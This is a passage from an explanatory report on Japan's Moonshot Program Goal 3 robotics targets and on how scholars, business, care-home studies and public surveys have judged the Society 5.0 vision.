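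The group did better on robots. It warned that joint development would take longer because experiments with moving machines take time, and data from the physical world are still scarce. In a July 2026 lecture, the Cabinet Office said that large amounts of such data were difficult to collect, and described how developers instead train robots on synthetic data from virtual worlds. According to *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (2026), a report by Kuniyoshi, the new director of Goal 3, robots can outdo people in particular areas but often need retraining or adjustment for a new job. The report also includes a survey of the 2025 humanoid market, which counted 6,624 humanoids for entertainment and 1,656 for manufacturing, but found no confirmed shipments for homes, care, farming or construction, where Japan most wants them.

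### How Goal 3 has fared

Researchers on Goal 3 have built prototypes and tested them in restricted settings. CSTI's evaluation mentions a humanoid for housework and nursing support, a robot system that found promising substances for making plants hardier, and a trial in which robots installed solar panels on an artificial lunar surface. CSTI called this steady progress. It did not say what share of people felt comfortable with the robots, although the 2030 target was 90 percent.

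The outside evaluators were harsher, concluding that part of the path to the program's milestones was unclear or that results had fallen short. Five of the eight projects earned an S rating, so the trouble was mostly in how the projects worked together. The evaluators found a gap between the previous director's idea that AI and robots should evolve together and what the projects did, and many good results stayed within a single project.

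In November 2025 CSTI deleted all three steps for 2030, and with them the only numerical test of public comfort in either goal. The Cabinet Office's English pages, *Moonshot Goal 1* and *Moonshot Goal 3*, still showed the old targets in 2026. The new aim is a prototype humanoid that can finish a series of tasks at a particular kind of site with human help, cope with changes along the way, and attract private investment. Researchers are also to lay the groundwork for a humanoid that can handle any situation. The aims for 2050 still include science and work in dangerous places, but the humanoid now comes first.

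The projects changed in 2026, when JST chose 14 of 53 applicants. The three largest projects will get 3 billion yen each over five years. One of these, led by Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University, aims to have a robot change an adult's nappy by 2030. This is a sensible test because the robot has to turn, clean and dress a person without hurting them. For the program as a whole, Kuniyoshi wants a robot to demonstrate at least one task by 2028 that earlier robots could not do. By 2030, the prototype should be able to do at least two kinds of work on site.

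Kuniyoshi is focusing on robots that learn from little data, have a good sense of touch and are safe around people, rather than trying to match American simulation or Chinese mass production. According to the Cabinet Office, the Strategy Promotion Council approved the plan on 14 July 2026 but pointed out that it needed more money.

The directors have stopped using the phrase "Society 5.0". Hagita's 2022 slides repeated the footnote about avatars in the Society 5.0 era. In April 2025, Goal 3's previous director still grouped the three targets under Society 5.0, in Fukuda (2025), *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*. The phrase does not appear in Hagita's report of March 2026 or in Kuniyoshi's of July. Hagita's argument is based on ageing and the shrinking workforce, and Kuniyoshi's on well-being and a government investment roadmap for AI and semiconductors. JST's page on the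 goal, *Moonshot Goal 3*, also starts from the low birthrate and ageing. The 7th Basic Plan cannot fully explain the change, because Hagita presented the March report three weeks before the Cabinet adopted the plan.

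## How scholars, business and the public have judged Society 5.0

Much of the outside comment on Society 5.0 was written before the Moonshot Goals or leaves them out, so it applies to the Moonshot Program only indirectly. Scholars have judged the vision mainly by reading and debating policy papers. The best field evidence concerns care robots, which the government supported through other schemes. The Cabinet Office asked the public about Society 5.0 in a 2025 survey, but not about the Moonshot Program.

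### Whether policy really changed

Carraz and Harayama, in *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*, argue that Society 5.0 marks a shift from technology-driven policy to policy that starts from society's problems. They write that the Japanese government helped industry catch up with the West through large projects with fixed technical aims. One of these, on computer chips, cost 130 billion yen between 1975 and 1985, and the companies involved became world leaders. Another, launched in the 1980s to develop a completely new "fifth generation" of computer, failed because advances in microprocessors soon made its goals obsolete. Once Japanese companies had reached the frontier, officials had less to tell them to copy. The 5th Basic Plan was meant to prepare the country for technology that nobody could predict.

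Harayama helped make this policy as an executive member of the government's science council. The paper describes how the executive members worked out the plan's guiding ideas among themselves, so it is good evidence of what they intended but weaker evidence of what changed. By the paper's own chronology, the shift began before Society 5.0, when the 4th plan, which followed the 2011 earthquake, departed from the 2nd plan's preference for four fields of research. Carraz and Harayama also concede that ministries and big companies still dominate, and that making room for ideas from below was difficult.

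Other supporters don't describe the vision as a break with technology-led policy. Atsushi Deguchi calls it "technology-driven and people-centric" in a prologue to a later book by H-UTokyo Lab., the joint laboratory of Hitachi and the University of Tokyo. The 7th plan lists 17 technologies, which looks like a partial return to choosing fields.

The fifth-generation computer is a more awkward precedent for the Moonshot Program than for Society 5.0, because the program also sets technical aims decades ahead. But CSTI has rewritten the 2030 targets for Goal 3, so the program can at least change course.

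Sceptics see Society 5.0 as an industrial strategy presented in social terms, and a fair amount of evidence supports them. Carraz and Harayama report that the Cabinet put Society 5.0 at the centre of its growth strategy in June 2017, as the key to ending Japan's long stagnation. Keidanren, the main business federation, had endorsed the idea within three months of its adoption and built an action plan around it in early 2017. Hitachi, Toyota, Panasonic and others wrote it into their corporate strategies. Hitachi's chairman, Hiroaki Nakanishi, had sat on CSTI when it drafted the 5th plan.

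Keidanren later broadened the concept by tying it to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, under the slogan "Society 5.0 for SDGs". Norihiro Takahashi, president of the state pension fund, GPIF, wrote that a joint study with Keidanren and the University of Tokyo had shown that companies promoting this version contribute to sustainability and growth. But Keidanren was itself promoting the slogan, and the university runs a laboratory devoted to Society 5.0, so the study is closer to an endorsement than an independent test.

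Growth was always half of the official definition of Society 5.0, so business enthusiasm doesn't show that the social aims are insincere. A better test would be a case where growth and social benefit conflicted and the government had to choose, but Carraz and Harayama don't offer one.

A more basic objection is that Society 5.0 is only a later stage of the information society, because better sensors and AI do not by themselves change who owns what or how people organise their work. Supporters reply that connecting separate systems across a whole society would be new. The Cabinet Office's 2025 survey gives the sceptics some support, because the "Society 5.0-related" services that people had used most were those that least justify a new name. According to the summary of the results, 55 percent had used cashless payment, for example by QR code, and 33 percent had used online banking and share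 dealing. Online banking is older than the 5th plan. Only 5.9 percent had tried a self-driving car or one with advanced driver assistance, and 3.4 percent had used smart energy management.

### Free choice and social control

Some of the more searching criticism comes from supporters of the vision. Deguchi and Karasawa (2020) ask how a society can satisfy individual wishes and still protect the common good. Their chapter, *Issues and Outlook*, is the last in an earlier book by the Hitachi and University of Tokyo laboratory.

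Deguchi and Karasawa expect a richer and more convenient society to increase people's desires. Some people would then use up shared resources, or mix only with others who share their values, so planners would have to regulate behaviour to some extent. The obvious method is reward and punishment, which technology could make cheaper by making it easier to monitor people. But Deguchi and Karasawa warn that this can backfire. People who save energy out of conviction may start to think they do it for the reward and lose the conviction, while people who feel pushed may waste energy on purpose when nobody is watching.

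Deguchi and Karasawa prefer subtle inducements such as nudges, which steer people without forcing them. People who do something without a reward tend to conclude that they wanted to do it, so a nudge may strengthen the values planners hope to encourage.

The argument rests on general findings from psychology, not on a trial in a real town. A nudge of this kind preserves the *feeling* of acting freely partly because people don't notice the influence. Deguchi and Karasawa acknowledge that some would dread a society that conditioned them without their knowledge. They ask who has the right to influence others in this way but don't answer. The Cabinet Office's promise to give citizens a central role would resolve this question only if citizens could reject a nudge.

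The chapter mentions online advertising as an existing inducement, and the 2025 survey suggests that people easily overlook this kind of influence. Only 5.8 percent of respondents said they had used or experienced personalised advertising or recommendations. Nearly all respondents must have seen some, since they all belonged to an online panel. Many probably took the question to mean services they had chosen to use, which would mean they did not think of advertising as something that happens to them.

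Nudges that suit each person would also require a lot of personal data. Plans to collect such data can lose the trust of a project's own experts, as happened with a smart district planned for Toronto's waterfront, which was not a Society 5.0 project. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to fill the district with sensors, and its privacy adviser, Ann Cavoukian, resigned in 2018 over how the data would be protected. The company abandoned the plan in 2020 but blamed economic uncertainty, so the case does not show that privacy worries alone can stop such a project.

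The philosopher Glenn McLaren objects to the aim of Society 5.0 itself, arguing that people develop intellectually and morally by overcoming obstacles, which a frictionless society would remove. This seems too sweeping, because the official plans largely address obstacles such as disability and distance from a doctor, which few people would want to keep for the sake of personal development. The objection is stronger against the Cabinet Office's example of a system that plans a traveller's whole day.

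### Robots as members of society

In *Who Will Be the Members of Society 5.0?*, Gladden (2019) points out the apparent paradox that the government wants a more human-centred society but plans to fill it with machines that decide and act for themselves. Autonomous robots and AI systems look at first like a new kind of member, as do people whose bodies and minds technology has altered. These two kinds closely resemble the aims of Goals 3 and 1 respectively, which CSTI set a few months later.

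Gladden argues that the expected members of Society 5.0 are less new than they seem. The study divides them into six categories, human and non-human, and finds a counterpart for each in earlier societies. Working animals and pets, for instance, have long taken part in human society without being citizens, and Gladden expects robots to have a similar position for the foreseeable future.

Gladden's analysis is conceptual and does not draw on observations of people living with robots. The comparison with animals makes the membership of Society 5.0 less strange, but it doesn't settle whether people would stay at the centre. Unlike the systems in Society 5.0, animals never analysed their owners' medical records or decided which route their owners should take. Gladden also warns that if people adopt such technologies to very different degrees, society could split into groups that live in the same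 place but have little to do with one another. This risk is particularly relevant to cybernetic avatars, which Working Group 1 hoped would instead bring people into society.

### Care robots in nursing homes

Ageing is the government's main argument for both Society 5.0 and AI robots, so nursing homes are a natural place to test the promise. The anthropologist James Wright did so in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), based on fieldwork between 2016 and 2020. Wright studied a nursing home in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, that tried three care robots for six weeks each, and a state laboratory that was developing such robots. Wright and Danely write in *Relatives and Robots* that Wright spent seven months at the home, partly to see how staff worked before the robots came.

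The three robots were Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a furry robot seal meant to comfort them; and Pepper, a small humanoid that helped with recreation. In a review of the book, Anne Allison of Duke University writes that some residents enjoyed the robots, especially Paro, but the staff objected. They felt that even Hug got in the way of the personal contact they owed residents, although more than half of the staff had back trouble from lifting. The director concluded that none of the robots saved enough work, and the home did not adopt them. Another review, *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), stresses that the robots added to the workload because they needed looking after too.

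Allison also reports that the laboratory's engineers had not asked care workers for their views. That may explain part of the failure, and engineers could correct it.

One nursing home cannot represent the whole country, and six weeks is a short time for staff to learn a new machine. But many other care facilities also did without robots. Wright cites a 2019 study of more than 9,000 facilities, only about 10 percent of which had introduced any kind of care robot.

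Economists have reached a more favourable conclusion from data on many homes. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed Japanese homes over time and found that those with robots employed more staff and kept them longer. These homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. Robots took over some tasks, which left staff more time for the human contact that Wright's care workers feared losing. But in a later brief, Lee and colleagues report that residents fell more often in homes with mobility robots, which help them move about.

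Well-run nursing homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to keep their staff, in which case the robots would explain little of the difference in staff retention. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, try to address this problem by using regional differences in robot subsidies. A home in a region with generous subsidies is more likely to buy a robot, however well it is run. If such homes also find it easier to keep staff, the robots are probably the reason. The researchers again found that robots made it easier to keep staff, and that homes employed more of some kinds of care workers and nurses. The method assumes that regions with generous robot subsidies do not also help their nursing homes in other ways. Stanford University (2026), where Eggleston works, announced the study's publication in August.

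Wright and the economists may both be right, because they studied different robots. Lee and colleagues found that monitoring robots had the strongest link with staffing, and none of Wright's three robots was mainly for monitoring. A sensor that monitors a sleeping resident can save a night worker a trip down the corridor without interfering with contact between the two.

Even the favourable findings do not quite support the government's argument that robots can make up for missing workers, because the homes with robots in these studies employed more people. This eases the shortage if robots keep workers from leaving the profession, but the country gains much less if the homes mostly attract staff from other homes.

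Allison writes that the government chose a technological solution over a human one, such as immigration. Vogt and Koenig give a more mixed picture. Japan had 1.49 million care workers in fiscal 2012 and expected to need about a million more by 2025. Policymakers brought in carers from Southeast Asia, encouraged women and older people to take up care work, and introduced robots. Many care facilities combine these approaches, so the practical question is how much robots add to the other measures.

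Wright's trials involved commercial machines of the 2010s, when the industry ministry was running a separate project to promote care robots, so the findings do not show how well the Moonshot Program's own robots work. The humanoids of Goal 3 are still prototypes, but they too could perform their tasks and still make a care worker's day harder. A demonstration of a robot changing a nappy would reveal this only if the researchers also measured how long staff spent preparing and supervising the robot.

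### What the public knows and wants

Most people in Japan have not heard of Society 5.0. According to the Cabinet Office, the share of respondents up to their sixties who knew at least the name rose from 12.9 percent in 2019 to 23.6 percent in 2021. Growth has been slow since then. In a September 2025 web survey of 3,500 people for the Cabinet Office, which also included people in their seventies and eighties, 27.6 percent knew at least the name, while nearly 88 percent had heard of generative AI. Only 3.8 percent said they could explain Society 5.0 to someone else.

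Even 27.6 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole. The surveyors recruited equal numbers from seven age groups, so people aged 16 to 19 made up a seventh of the sample, far more than their share of the population. They were also the most likely to know the term. Sixty percent of men aged 16 to 19 had heard of it, compared with fewer than 20 percent of women in their thirties and older.

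Respondents then read a description of the society that the government has in mind, and 34.5 percent said they still did not understand it, up from 29.1 percent in 2021. This is a problem because the vision's main use is to give people a common goal.

When asked whether Japan should realise Society 5.0, 55.2 percent of respondents said yes, down from 58.9 percent a year earlier, and 24.7 percent said no. But more than half of those in favour said the subject did not interest them. Their support seems real but shallow, as one might expect, since most had only just learned what Society 5.0 was. About two thirds of respondents felt little or no change towards Society 5.0 in Japan as a whole, usually because they did not notice it in their daily lives.

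Hopes exceeded worries in eight of the nine fields in the survey, and people were most positive about public administration. The exception was transport, where respondents were judging the spread of self-driving vehicles.

Opinion on medicine seems to have improved. In its review of the 5th plan, the Cabinet Office found more worry than hope about a future in which AI diagnoses illness and robots perform remote surgery. In 2025, 33.7 percent of respondents felt more hope than worry about the medical field, and 23.2 percent felt more worry than hope. However, the earlier questionnaire described dangers such as a malfunctioning surgical robot, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

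The surveyors also asked how important 14 policy goals for Society 5.0 were. Safety from disasters came first, with 64.3 percent calling it important. Merging cyberspace with physical space, the defining feature of Society 5.0, came last, with 38.9 percent. People can want safer towns without caring how the data flow, and the results suggest that the government would find it easier to win support for particular benefits than for the vision as a whole.

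### The complaint about research

Another criticism is that ten years of planning around a vision did nothing to stop the decline of Japanese research. The government's 7th plan gives this some support, since it puts the revival of science first.

Researchers and business people raised related complaints in November 2025, at three public meetings the Cabinet Office held on the coming plan. According to the contractor's summary, speakers in Osaka said that assessing researchers by short-term measures, such as the number of papers, discouraged playful and original work. They also complained that fixed-term contracts broke up teams and administrative work took up research time. In Nagoya, one speaker asked the government to stop investing only in fields that looked likely to succeed.

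These are opinions from invited panels, and the speakers blamed contracts, assessment and paperwork, not Society 5.0. Underfunding may be another cause, since the government was missing its investment targets long before it had such a vision. The fair criticism of Society 5.0 is therefore that it left these older problems unsolved. The Moonshot Program's long-term funding eases one of them for the researchers it selects, but does little for scientists whose work fits none of its goals.
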